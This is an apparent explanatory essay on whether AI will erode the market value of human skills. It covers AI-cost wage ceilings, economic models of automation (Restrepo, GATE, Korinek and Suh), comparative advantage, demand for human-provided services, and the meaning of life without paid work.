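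Narayanan and Kapoor have made one prediction about ability that could fail sooner. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. The best models probably already match top human forecasters on ForecastBench. A clear and lasting AI lead over such teams by 2029 would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong on this point, though it would not show that insurers and regulators were moving any faster.

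## The case that most human skills will lose their market value

Insurers, regulators and old habits can delay the use of AI by many years. But once buyers can freely choose between a person and an AI that does a task equally well, they won't pay the person more than the AI costs. The AI's price therefore caps the wage for that task, and that price is falling fast.

### The wage ceiling

A task that takes a person an hour might take an AI two million tokens. At $5 per million tokens, the AI costs $10, so customers who can buy it and have no preference for a person won't pay a person more than $10 for that hour. Someone who used to charge $40 has to accept $10, move to work that AI does less well, or find customers who specifically want a person.

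Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 13 each year. At that rate, the $10 ceiling would fall to about 77 cents after one year and 6 cents after two. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

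Prices fall fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye find that they fall 75-fold a year just after AI first reaches a given score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold yearly fall. Even a 4.7-fold fall would lower the ceiling from $10 to about $2 in a year, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact rate.

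How far the ceiling on human pay falls depends more on what else the buyer has to pay for. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that work also needs retries, checks and a person to sign off, and that these costs probably fall much more slowly. Suppose the AI's work costs $10 today and $0.77 next year, and someone paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking it. The buyer's total falls from $20 to $10.77, so the ceiling falls by less than half. Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the price fall comes from investors covering AI companies' losses, which can't go on indefinitely.

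The price of AI also puts no ceiling on pay for work that AI does badly. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff's work. It reports in *Our latest work* that none met the standard it expects of an employee, so cheap tokens do not yet lower pay for those tasks. When a model does meet that standard, the price of using AI for them may fall as steeply as the prices of other new AI abilities have.

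### Pay as the cost of replacing a person

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where wages would end up. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, starts from two assumptions. AI can eventually do every kind of work if it has enough computation, including physical work through machines, and the world's computing capacity keeps growing without limit. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

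X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the computation used on it, and α is the computation needed to replace one unit of human work. While α is infinite, only people can do the work.

Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods, advancing science and defending the country. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed, as may be true of crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

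The human workforce doesn't grow along with computing capacity, so any bottleneck left entirely to people would eventually hold up everything else. AI therefore ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. People may permanently keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because automating it would cost more than paying them to do it.

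If all work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skill, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + C × H)

Here Q is total computation, H is the number of workers, C is the computation needed to replace one worker, and A is the output from one extra unit of computation. One more worker is worth exactly as much as C more units of computation, which gives

wage = A × C

labour share = (C × H) / (Q + C × H)

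As computing capacity grows, A, C and the wage settle at fixed levels. The labour share still tends to zero, because Q keeps growing while C × H stays the same. People in supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than A × C, because firms would automate it at any higher wage.

A worker with several skills should specialise in the task that would take the most computation to automate, which may not be the task people find hardest. Adding up a spreadsheet takes almost no computation, but walking over uneven ground takes a great deal.

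Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The estimate for computers is out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which adds about 4 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second at the H100's peak rate.

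Even so, eight billion brains performing 10¹⁷ operations a second each would far exceed today's computers. If the world's computers now perform 10²² operations a second and their capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's latest estimate of the growth rate, they would match all human brains in about twelve years. The labour share in Restrepo's formula would then be 50%, and ten years later it would be below 0.01%.

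Replacing a worker may take much less computation than running a brain. At the speed used in the earlier data-centre estimate, one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about 8 × 10¹² operations a second, less than a thousandth of the lowest estimate for the brain. The model can't do everything a person can, but for the work it can do, a wage ceiling based on brain estimates is far too high.

### Why lower prices need not mean lower living standards

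Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, which is hard to reconcile with a 77-cent ceiling. In his proof, some workers set up a zone without AI and produce things the old way. They could earn their old wages there, so in a competitive economy total wages outside the zone cannot be lower. The result applies only to the total, so individual workers can still lose a great deal.

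The ceiling is in dollars, but what matters to a worker is what those dollars buy. If AI made everything 13 times cheaper, 77 cents would buy what $10 buys now. In Restrepo's terms, replacing a worker would take less computation (C), but each unit of computation would produce more (A). The chip market shows some sign of this. Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Alex Imas and Epoch AI's head of economics, Phil Trammell, pointed out that an H100 costs more to rent now than it did three years ago because smarter models have made each chip more useful.

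The proof fails if production also needs something scarce that AI cannot multiply, such as land, because the zone without AI would have to outbid AI firms for it. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* bases its argument on diminishing returns, which means that each extra worker adds less when other inputs are limited. Suppose land accounts for a tenth of the value of output, and AI multiplies the effective workforce a million times while machines and buildings keep pace. In a standard production function, the wage falls by three-quarters. Whether someone could survive on the remaining quarter depends on how rents and food prices change.

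People can also live on income other than wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while living standards rise sharply, partly because people earn income from investments. All three work at Mechanize, a company trying to automate work, so they have an interest in making this future sound attractive. How well someone with no savings lives would depend on what the state provides. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income or treating computing capacity as a public resource.

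### Why wages may rise before they fall

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) simulates how investment in computing leads to automation and growth. For each task that AI can do, it calculates the number of "digital workers" by dividing the computation devoted to the task by the computation needed to do one person's share of it. The model treats tasks as complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of all the others.

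80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* describes two simulations. In the first, AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them in the early 2030s, and wages rise about tenfold until around 2037 and then crash to zero. In the second, people remain necessary for 1% of tasks, and wages rise indefinitely.

An example with two tasks shows why the last few tasks matter so much. Suppose an accounting firm needs both bookkeeping and client meetings, and its output is

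Y = a × b / (a + b)

where a is the number of workers on the books and b the number in meetings, counting people and digital workers alike. A worker's pay is the output that one more worker would add, which in meetings is (a / (a + b))². The firm employs ten people throughout and assigns everyone where they add most.

| What AI can do | Digital workers | Output | Pay per person | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
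| Neither task | 0 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Bookkeeping only | 30 | 7.5 | 0.56 | 75% |
| Bookkeeping only | 90 | 9 | 0.81 | 90% |
| Both tasks | 90 | 25 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Both tasks | 990 | 250 | 0.25 | 1% |

As long as AI can only keep the books, all ten people meet clients, and their time becomes more valuable as bookkeeping becomes plentiful. Once AI can meet clients too, the firm puts 50 workers on each task. Output nearly triples, but pay falls by 69%, because another person now adds no more output than another copy of the AI would. Adding 900 more digital workers increases the firm's output tenfold without changing anyone's pay, which illustrates Restrepo's result.

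With half the work left to people, pay in this example can rise to at most four times its starting level. With many equal tasks instead of two, a similar formula gives a maximum of 1 / (share of tasks left to people)². If people keep 1% of the tasks, pay can rise up to 10,000-fold. This is why GATE gives such different results for automating 99% of tasks and automating all of them.

But "indefinitely" is probably too strong. In the description of 80,000 Hours' own chart, wages level off at a high level in the 99% case, and GATE's equations imply the same. GATE includes no technological progress outside AI, so output per person is eventually limited by the 1% of tasks that people do.

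The wage paths also rest on optimistic assumptions about the years before the crash. GATE simulates an all-knowing planner who makes the best possible use of the economy's resources, and by default displaced workers move to other tasks without friction. It can also simulate an economy in which nobody changes tasks, but nothing in between. Wages can fall to zero in GATE, rather than to the starting wage as in the table, because its production function also includes buildings, machines and land, which can become scarce when there are many digital workers.

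### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek, now an economist at Anthropic, and Donghyun Suh explain why wages could collapse even if people still have many tasks to do. They divide work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. A rising "automation index" marks the hardest task that machines can do.

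People keep their advantage over machines only while capital is plentiful enough. Measuring capital by the number of people whose work it could do, labour stays scarce as long as

capital per worker > share of tasks automated / share not automated

For wages to stay above what a machine earns, the economy needs more than one worker's worth of machines per person if half of all tasks are automated, and more than 99 if 99% are. With fewer machines, there are too many people for the tasks only they can do, so some compete with machines for the other tasks, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. The 1% of tasks reserved for people in GATE can therefore support high wages only if the economy has already built an enormous number of digital workers.

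In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, pay growth during the first 80% of automation is a poor guide to what follows. The example assumes ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are very poor substitutes for one another. By their formula, pay rises to nearly seven times its starting level by the time machines can do 82% of tasks. It then falls by about 85%, returning to its starting level when machines can do 91% of tasks, even though they still can't do the other 9%.

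Korinek and Suh then let capital grow and simulate four futures.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant share of the remaining tasks each year, but never all | Rise forever, at roughly the past century's pace |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse much sooner |
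| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail that stays human | Collapse, then recover as capital catches up |

In the baseline AGI scenario, wages collapse before machines can do everything, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also stresses. Output in the two AGI scenarios grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual. The 5- and 20-year dates for AGI are model inputs taken from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate, not evidence about when AGI will arrive.

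Averages could also hide a growing gap between workers. In an extension where people differ in skill, a shrinking group of "superstars" earns more and more while automation devalues most of the workforce. In another, slowing automation brings workers significant gains, but the economy loses a growing share of its potential output.

How suddenly a person's pay would fall depends on what limits automation. Restrepo shows that if computing capacity is scarce, firms wait until automating a task is worth the computation, so wages change gradually. If capacity is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a wage can drop as soon as AI can do every task in someone's job.

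The high rent for old chips suggests that computing capacity is scarce now, which makes the gradual path more likely. 80,000 Hours expects that AGI would at first be too expensive to use in low-paid jobs. But the price of new abilities falls steeply, so this might not protect any particular job for long.

### If AI does only the cognitive work

Korinek and Suh suggest that their fourth scenario could occur if AI rapidly automated cognitive jobs but left a long tail of harder tasks. Physical work might make up much of that tail. People who do it would gain from cheap planning, design and paperwork, as the people who met clients did in the earlier example, but they would also have to compete with office workers who had lost their jobs.

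Under the same formula, 50 people in cognitive work and 50 in physical work would each earn 0.25. If AI then supplies the equivalent of 150 cognitive workers and the displaced people stop working, pay for physical work more than doubles, to 0.56. If they all retrain for physical jobs instead, it rises only to 0.36. Most of the gain therefore depends on how hard the jobs are to enter. People can learn to serve in a restaurant quickly, but becoming an electrician takes years of training.

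The Anthropic Institute's economic scenarios cover this case up to 2030. Korinek, Jones and colleagues model AI automating cognitive work while displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that AI does 4% of all tasks by 2030 in the modest scenario and 12% in the substantial one.

In the extreme scenario, nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact...* (2026), so fewer than 7 in every 100 workers move to a new job. If 40 of every 100 jobs were physical and all of these workers took one, the number of people in physical work would rise by less than 18%. This influx is much smaller than in the example where everybody retrains, but that is because so many people remain unemployed.

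In the extreme scenario in The State of AI, cognitive workers' pay ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and 17.9% of them are unemployed. If employers cannot easily cut wages, pay is 2.8% higher but unemployment reaches 24%. A minimum wage or a union contract could therefore protect the pay of people who keep their jobs but cause more people to lose theirs.

The whole economy gains almost three times as much as cognitive workers lose. Compensating them fully would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of US Social Security and Medicare combined, and everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. These figures come from a deliberately extreme scenario, and its designers don't estimate how likely it is.

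Alex Imas told Patel that automation took about twenty years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace telephone operators, although the technology already existed. Most found other work, but at lower pay and often with too few hours. Imas thinks such a slow decline could be one of the worst outcomes politically, because governments respond faster to a sudden jump in unemployment.

AI has already benefited one kind of physical work. 80,000 Hours reports that, on 2025 pay scales, unionised electricians in Northern Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, earned $59.50 an hour, 37% more than the union's national average. Some made over $200,000 a year with overtime. However, this boom depends on construction and would end if investment in data centres stopped.

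### How far robots lag behind

Language models learned from trillions of words on the internet, but the internet has no comparable record of physical movement. 80,000 Hours suggests that collecting one might take millions of robots working for years. It expects automation to take longest for work such as plumbing and surgery, which needs complex movements, takes place in unpredictable surroundings and leaves little room for error.

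Automated driving is much further along. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several cities, and its Californian business grew by 14.6% a month between May 2023 and April 2025, or about fivefold a year. But driving only involves steering, accelerating and braking, while a plumber might have to crawl under a sink, loosen a corroded joint and feel whether the new one is tight.

Even a robot that could do all this would not immediately push down every wage. 80,000 Hours estimates that doing all physical jobs would take about a billion robots, while current production is only millions a year. Suppose factories make four million suitable robots in the first year. The total would reach a billion after about twelve years if output grew by half every year, or about eight if it doubled every year. AI that can do engineers' work might help design better robots and factories, but they would still have to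 be built.

Robots would then put a ceiling on wages for physical work too. A robot that cost $50,000 and worked 4,000 hours a year for five years would cost $2.50 an hour, before electricity, repairs and software. But while robots were scarce, their owners could charge almost a human's wage for the robots' work, so downward pressure on pay would start in the jobs where robots saved their owners the most money.

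## The case that human work will keep its value

A low wage ceiling doesn't by itself put anyone out of work, because people can still find buyers if they charge less than the ceiling. Economists who expect people to keep earning a decent living make two arguments. The first is that if there is never enough AI for everything, people will do the work that AI is too valuable to do. The second is that some buyers prefer a person, and would even if AI were free.

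### Comparative advantage

Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, begins with two growers. If they spend all their time on one crop, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up two carrots for each banana she grows, while Adam gives up four. Adam therefore has a *comparative advantage* in carrots, meaning that he gives up fewer bananas per carrot than Betty does. He should grow carrots even though she can grow more of them.

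Suppose Adam and Betty each start by dividing their time equally between carrots and bananas. Together they grow 9 carrots and 3.5 bananas. If Adam grows only carrots and Betty spends 70% of her time on bananas, they still get 3.5 bananas, but now they have 11 carrots.

Hendrickson then makes Adam ten times as productive at both crops. Adam can now grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas, far more than Betty, but he still gives up four carrots for each banana, so Betty should still grow bananas. If AI takes Adam's place, then by this argument people will have something useful to do however good AI becomes.

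We can infer much less from the theorem about what people will earn. Betty and Adam both gain from trade at any price between two and four carrots per banana, so her five bananas bring her between 10 and 20 carrots. If the price is 2.2 carrots, she gets 11, one more than she could grow herself. If she needs 12 to survive, she starves even though she gained from trade. The theorem also assumes that she keeps her field, but she could be outbid for the land, like the workers in Restrepo's zone without AI.

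### When AI is cheap to copy

Adam needs Betty because he can't be in two places at once. A company that wants more of both crops can run another copy of its AI, so people will still have work only if copies are scarce or expensive.

Hendrickson gives a rule for a firm choosing between a worker and AI. Let w be the wage, c the price of a unit of computing, and L and A the amounts of a task that a worker and a unit of computing can do. The firm hires the worker if w/L < c/A, which means

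w < c × L/A

Suppose an hour of AI costs $20, and in that hour it does 50 times as much bookkeeping as a person could in the same time, but only twice as much client advice. The person can charge up to 40 cents an hour for bookkeeping or $10 for advice, so she should advise clients. If AI then becomes ten times as productive at both, advice is still her comparative advantage, but the most she can charge for it falls to $1 an hour unless the price of computing rises.

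Hendrickson expects the price of computing to rise relative to wages, because better AI makes computing more valuable and every extra agent adds to the demand for it. He also argues that the number of tasks isn't fixed, because a richer economy divides work more finely and cheap labour encourages firms to invent new uses for it. He concedes that comparative advantage would be little comfort to workers if wages fell to subsistence level. That depends partly on whether firms find it more profitable to invest in automation or in new tasks for people.

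The economics writer Noah Smith takes a more hopeful view in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, the same computing power could produce $1,000 of value in a doctor's appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering, while a human doctor would produce $200 in the appointment. The AI is the better doctor, but using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering work, so the human sees the patient.

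This result depends on computing being scarce enough to cost $2,000. Suppose companies build so much of it that the price falls to $50. If five human appointments are worth one AI appointment, the human doctor can charge no more than $10. Even $10 is too high, since few patients would trade one good appointment for five mediocre ones. Smith replies that no amount of computing makes comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society finds more valuable things to do with AI and bids the price of computing up again.

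For wages to hold steady, though, the price of computing has to rise as fast as AI's productivity. Rents for old H100 chips have risen, which supports Smith and Hendrickson's argument, but the rise is small compared with the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given benchmark score. Comparative advantage would keep people in work on tasks like those in the benchmarks only at rapidly falling pay. They would do better to move to tasks on which AI is improving slowly, but those tasks may change. Smith worries that medicine could pass from people to AI and back within a decade, and that medical schools would have withered by the time human doctors were needed again.

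### Which kinds of scarcity help workers

Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that physical limits will keep computing scarce. A transistor gate can't be narrower than a carbon atom, so density can improve only about 140-fold. Computing also needs land, capital and electricity. But companies can build more chips and write more efficient software without shrinking transistors, and a 140-fold improvement would be enough to push many wages very low.

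A shortage of chips would help human workers, but a shortage of land or energy would hurt them. Expensive chips make workers more competitive with AI, and people don't need chips to live. They do need food, heating and housing, so if the owners of AI bid up the price of energy and land, the same wage buys less. Smith compares this to what happened to horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Once there were motor vehicles, city land and human effort were worth more in other uses than in keeping horses.

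Smith thinks governments would probably step in before people went hungry, and he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land. He also suspects that chip factories will limit AI before energy does, since the cost of building one doubles about every four years. If he is right, the resulting chip shortage would protect workers.

Economists can accept the theorem and still expect wages to collapse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* explains that once prices adjust, machines won't necessarily do every task they could do better than people. People also keep some work in Restrepo's model, where their wages settle at the cost of the computing that could replace them.

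A more damaging objection is that adding a human step could lower the quality or speed of work that AI otherwise does by itself, as Phil Trammell of Epoch AI agreed in a June 2026 conversation with Patel. Suppose a $10,000 design goes through ten stages, and AI gets each stage right 99% of the time. The whole design is then right about 90% of the time. If a person who is right 90% of the time takes over one stage, the design's success rate falls to 82%, and the firm expects to lose about $820. It would refuse the person's help even for free, unless it could earn more than $820 with the computing it saved.

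### The relational sector

The second argument is about products that buyers value partly because a person made or provided them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this part of the economy the *relational sector* and expects it to grow as AI makes everything else cheap.

His argument starts from *structural change*, the movement of spending and workers between sectors as an economy grows. In 1900, about 40% of American workers were in farming. Today fewer than 2% are, although Americans eat more. Machines made food cheaper, and because people could only eat so much, they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services.

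Whether a sector gains or loses from growth depends on its *income elasticity*, the percentage by which spending on its products rises when income rises by 1%. If a household's income grows by 10% and it spends 3% more on groceries, the elasticity of groceries is 0.3, and they take up a smaller share of its budget. If it spends 15% more on music lessons, their elasticity is 1.5, and their share grows. At that elasticity, a household whose income quadrupled would spend eight times as much on lessons, which doubles their share. (This can't go on forever, because the share can't exceed 100%.)

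Imas thinks relational products have a high income elasticity. He relies on a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who found that rising incomes account for more than 75% of past structural change and changes in relative prices for only about a quarter. He also points to American spending in 2022, when the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth. The gap was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

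These figures show that richer people buy more from sectors that employ a lot of people, but not that they are paying for the human involvement. A restaurant meal includes the food and the room, and a private school can offer smaller classes and a route to a good university. Imas's example of Starbucks is also ambiguous. The company tried to run its cafés with fewer staff and more automation, decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas. But its chief executive credited ceramic cups and better seats as well as handwritten notes, and only the notes have to come from a person.

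### Experiments on human-made goods

Imas's own experiments come closer to testing the preference itself. With Kristóf Madarász, he found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that randomly chosen others could not have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone.

With Graelin Mandel, he then asked people to bid for art prints and varied how much they said AI had contributed. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print, but only 21% to the value of an AI-generated one. People seemed to feel that anyone could reproduce AI art, however few copies existed. (Imas gave Patel a stronger version, in which the number of copies made no difference to the price of AI prints.)

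The experiments explain why a collector might pay extra for a painting by a person. They are weaker evidence about nursing, since exclusivity is rarely why patients value a nurse. Imas argues that a carer's attention, memory and warmth are part of the service. This is plausible, but the print experiment doesn't test it.

The occupations he expects to last include nurses, therapists, teachers, childcare workers, fitness instructors, personal chefs, tailors, craft brewers, live performers and spiritual guides. He also expects newer ones, such as "provenance certifiers", who would presumably vouch that a person made something. He doesn't expect prompt engineering or monitoring AI systems to last. According to Imas, education, care, hospitality, therapy and local services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That figure includes many workers whom customers never see,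 such as hotel laundry staff, and most of the others have their jobs at least partly because no machine can do them yet.

A job can also be relational in only one of its tasks. Imas told Patel that AI might take over a doctor's insurance forms and phone calls while patients still paid more to hear a diagnosis from a person. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to ask people what they would pay for a service with and without each human step, and Imas says these data don't exist.

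### Songs in medieval Mongolia

In the arts, people have kept some jobs long after machines could do them. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* points out that human pianists have survived a century of self-playing pianos, and that people will go to hear a bad bar band when they could listen to a great Johnny Cash recording. But the survival of these jobs doesn't show that the sector can employ many people. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US GDP, less than mining, and wages in the sector come to under 0.6%.

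Those figures come from Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), in which Trammell argues that demand for people will probably slow the fall in the labour share but not stop it. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. People are now vastly richer but still spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors kept creating new things to buy, such as cars and phones.

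Trammell puts this in a formula. If K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person, L the quantity of human services and N the range of machine-made goods, a person's satisfaction is

N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Each extra unit adds less satisfaction than the one before, and prices are proportional to the satisfaction the last unit adds. If K, L and N all start at 1, people spend half their money on human services. The table shows what happens as K grows while L stays at 1.

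| Machine-made goods (K) | Share spent on people if the range of goods is fixed | Share spent on people if the range grows as fast as K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 1% |

If the range of goods is fixed, people eventually have all they want of each one, so machine-made goods become almost worthless and nearly all spending goes to people. If new goods arrive as fast as output grows, people never tire of machine-made goods. Trammell expects AI to be very good at inventing new goods, which makes the outcome in the last column more likely. As a modern parallel, he cites the original Coca-Cola, whose share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%. Its maker had a monopoly on the drink, but other companies kept inventing new ones.

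Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison, because the relational sector includes teaching and care. He thinks craft work declined because most buyers were too poor to turn down a cheap machine-made chair, and he thinks richer buyers may return to it. He notes that today's billionaires buy handmade clothes and art. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell answers that this doesn't show what everyone would buy with a billionaire's income in the future, when there will be more goods to choose from, just as you couldn't predict how an American on $40,000 spends money today from how someone equally rich spent it in medieval England.

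Trammell is more convincing about performers in this exchange. The history of teaching and nursing is less informative, because machines have never been able to do most of that work. Imas accepts that the labour share could fall to zero if machine-made goods multiplied fast enough and human services did not. But new kinds of human services appear too, and Smith points out that nobody worked as a dance therapist in 1950.

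People's time is also limited, and an evening at the theatre is one they can't spend on something else. Trammell argues that as machine-made entertainment improves, people might turn down human performances even if they were free. He thinks the same will happen with human taxi drivers.

The dispute between Imas and Trammell matters less for workers than it seems to, because it is mainly about labour's share of income. Imas doesn't claim that this share will hold up, but if it fell from 60% to 1% while real output grew a hundredfold, total pay would still rise by two-thirds. Trammell doesn't claim that wages must fall, but warns that most of the pay could go to a few star entertainers.

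### Who would pay for human services

In *notes on AI, labor, and China* (jasmi.news), the journalist Jasmine Sun doubts that most people could afford much of what the relational sector sells. When her therapist doubled the hourly rate, Sun stopped going and talked more to Claude. She worries that people will work as servants to the very rich while making do with cheap digital services.

The relational sector could employ most workers only if ordinary people had enough money to be its customers too, whether from wages, investments or the state. Sun would like every pupil to have their own teacher, for instance, but few families could pay a full-time salary for each child. If only the richest 1% bought personal services, each of them would need about fifty full-time staff to employ half of everyone else. Sun points out that rich people have only 24 hours in a day and can use only so many trainers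 and life coaches.

Crowding could push wages down here, as it could in physical work. Sun says this has happened in China, where a shortage of office jobs has sent many graduates into low-paid services, and delivery workers earn around $14 a day. Imas says his argument fits rich countries best. Poorer countries that make commodities for rich ones could lose their customers to automation before becoming rich enough to support a large relational sector.

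Another problem, which Collier raises in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, is that people might get relational jobs through their connections. She looks at groups whose social position depended more on relationships than on work, including French courtiers and Italian Americans in 1950s Boston. These groups tended to distrust outsiders and punish people who behaved differently. None of them was a labour market, so the comparison is loose, but a newcomer who is good at caring for people might struggle to find clients if families hired only people they already knew.

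### Whether the preference would last

Someone who prefers a human therapist today may do so only because she thinks humans are better at therapy. Suppose a client would pay up to $150 for a session with a person and $30 for one with an AI. If she became convinced that a new AI helped patients just as much as a person, she might pay up to $110 for it. Then $80 of the $120 difference reflected quality, and only $40 was a preference for a person. If competition pushed the price of the new AI down to $1, a human therapist could charge her at most $41.

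Such preferences therefore raise the wage ceiling by a fixed amount, which differs from buyer to buyer. For some people and services, the amount is negative. Sun observes that many people, including rich ones, prefer Waymo's driverless taxis to human drivers, and video appointments to visiting a doctor.

People might also get used to AI carers and companions. Discussing this with Patel, Imas suggested that evolution would favour people who want human company, because they are more likely to find a partner and have children. Even if he is right, this would take many generations, too long to help anyone choosing a career now. The preference for humans might also weaken in some services and survive in others. For example, people pay to watch Magnus Carlsen play chess although computers have long been stronger, but few insist that a human calculate their bank balance.

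### Preference, law and trust

Jobs that resist automation do so for different reasons, and the protection could end in different ways.

| What keeps a person in the job | Example | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers prefer a person | Live singer | They come to like a machine-made alternative as much |
| The law requires a person | Judge | The government changes the law |
| Buyers don't yet trust AI | Lawyer checking a contract that could ruin a company | AI builds up a good record, or someone agrees to cover its mistakes |

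The law can protect a job even when customers wouldn't pay extra for a human to do it. Imas expects licensing and liability to protect lawyers' jobs in this way. Sun reports that a labour arbitration body in Beijing recently ruled that an employer broke the law by firing someone because AI could do the job. Such a ruling helps people who already have jobs but doesn't make employers hire anyone new. Trammell expects legal barriers to be temporary, because societies that let AI make more decisions may outcompete those that don't. The barriers could still last several decades, long enough for a whole career.

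Licences also limit how many people can enter an occupation, so unlike customers' preference for humans, they can protect pay from an influx of workers. Nurses have both protections, while life coaches usually have only the preference and compete with anyone who decides to become one.

Trust is probably the least durable of the three, since it depends on AI's record, which can improve quickly. Some office jobs may lack even this protection. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues that many people in routine cognitive jobs keep them because they have personal connections and their organisations move slowly, and predicts that this slowness will fade.

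The accountant's forty-hour week includes all of these. The law may require a person for part of the three hours she spends reviewing and signing. She spends five hours giving advice, which some clients want from her because they don't trust a model with a decision about their business, and others because they like talking to her. Only the second group would keep paying extra if they knew AI's advice was as good as hers. She spends another eight hours chasing clients for missing papers. A friendly voice may get the receipts sooner, but a client who finds the calls annoying might gladly pay less to have software send the reminders.

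## Activities and institutions whose value does not depend on output

A skill can lose its market value and still matter to the person who has it. Parents read to their children without pay, and most of them wouldn't stop because software could read aloud more fluently. If AI did most of today's paid work, people would spend more of their lives on unpaid activities, and they would depend on governments and courts that no longer needed much from them.

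Powell (2026), in *Distinguishing Labor from Work*, separates two things that people usually call work. The first, which he calls labour, is activity we do only to get something else and would drop without regret if we could get it another way. He would abolish labour if he could. The second is effort we choose, which he would keep. The accountant's job includes both. She would probably never miss matching transactions, but she might miss advising a family whose business she has followed for twenty years.

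### Two pictures of life without jobs

The philosopher John Danaher would welcome the end of paid work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that employment gives bosses too much power over people, takes up too much of their time and makes many of them unhappy. He worries more about automation outside the workplace. If machines also make the scientific discoveries and solve the moral and political problems, human effort no longer makes much difference to what happens in the world, and people lose an important source of achievement.

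Danaher's preferred answer is a life built around games, in a broad sense he takes from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. A machine that gets the ball there more efficiently doesn't threaten the game, because efficiency isn't the aim.

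In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers how much purpose people could lose. Under what he calls shallow redundancy, people no longer need jobs but still have plenty of useful things to do in their free time. Under deep redundancy, many of those activities are no longer useful either. There is little practical reason to exercise if a pill keeps you just as fit, or to choose your own furniture if an AI can predict your taste better than you can. Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure and absorbing experiences, and could set themselves artificial goals. Some real purposes might also remain because other people care who does a thing, as when your sister wants you, and not a better singer, to sing at her wedding.

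Applying Bostrom's question to some everyday activities gives roughly the following.

| Activity | What AI could supply | What would still need you |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The answer, and a patient teacher | Understanding it yourself |
| Play | Better moves | The contest with your opponent |
| Craft | A better chair | Having made this one |
| Care | Lifting, monitoring and conversation | Being this child's parent |
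| Friendship | Company and advice at any hour | A history with someone who chose you |

The last two are less secure than they look because they need another person to want them, and a friend, for example, may prefer an AI's company to yours. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that few people can get unlimited affection and patience from other humans, that AI can readily supply both, and that a growing number of users already describe AI models as close friends.

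In Marginal Revolution's *My talk at DeepMind* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen predicts that people will struggle with too much meaning rather than too little, to the point of exhaustion, and says AI has made him busier. But Cowen has a large audience and a job he evidently enjoys, so people who have lost jobs are better evidence about what happens to everyone else.

### What people lose with a job

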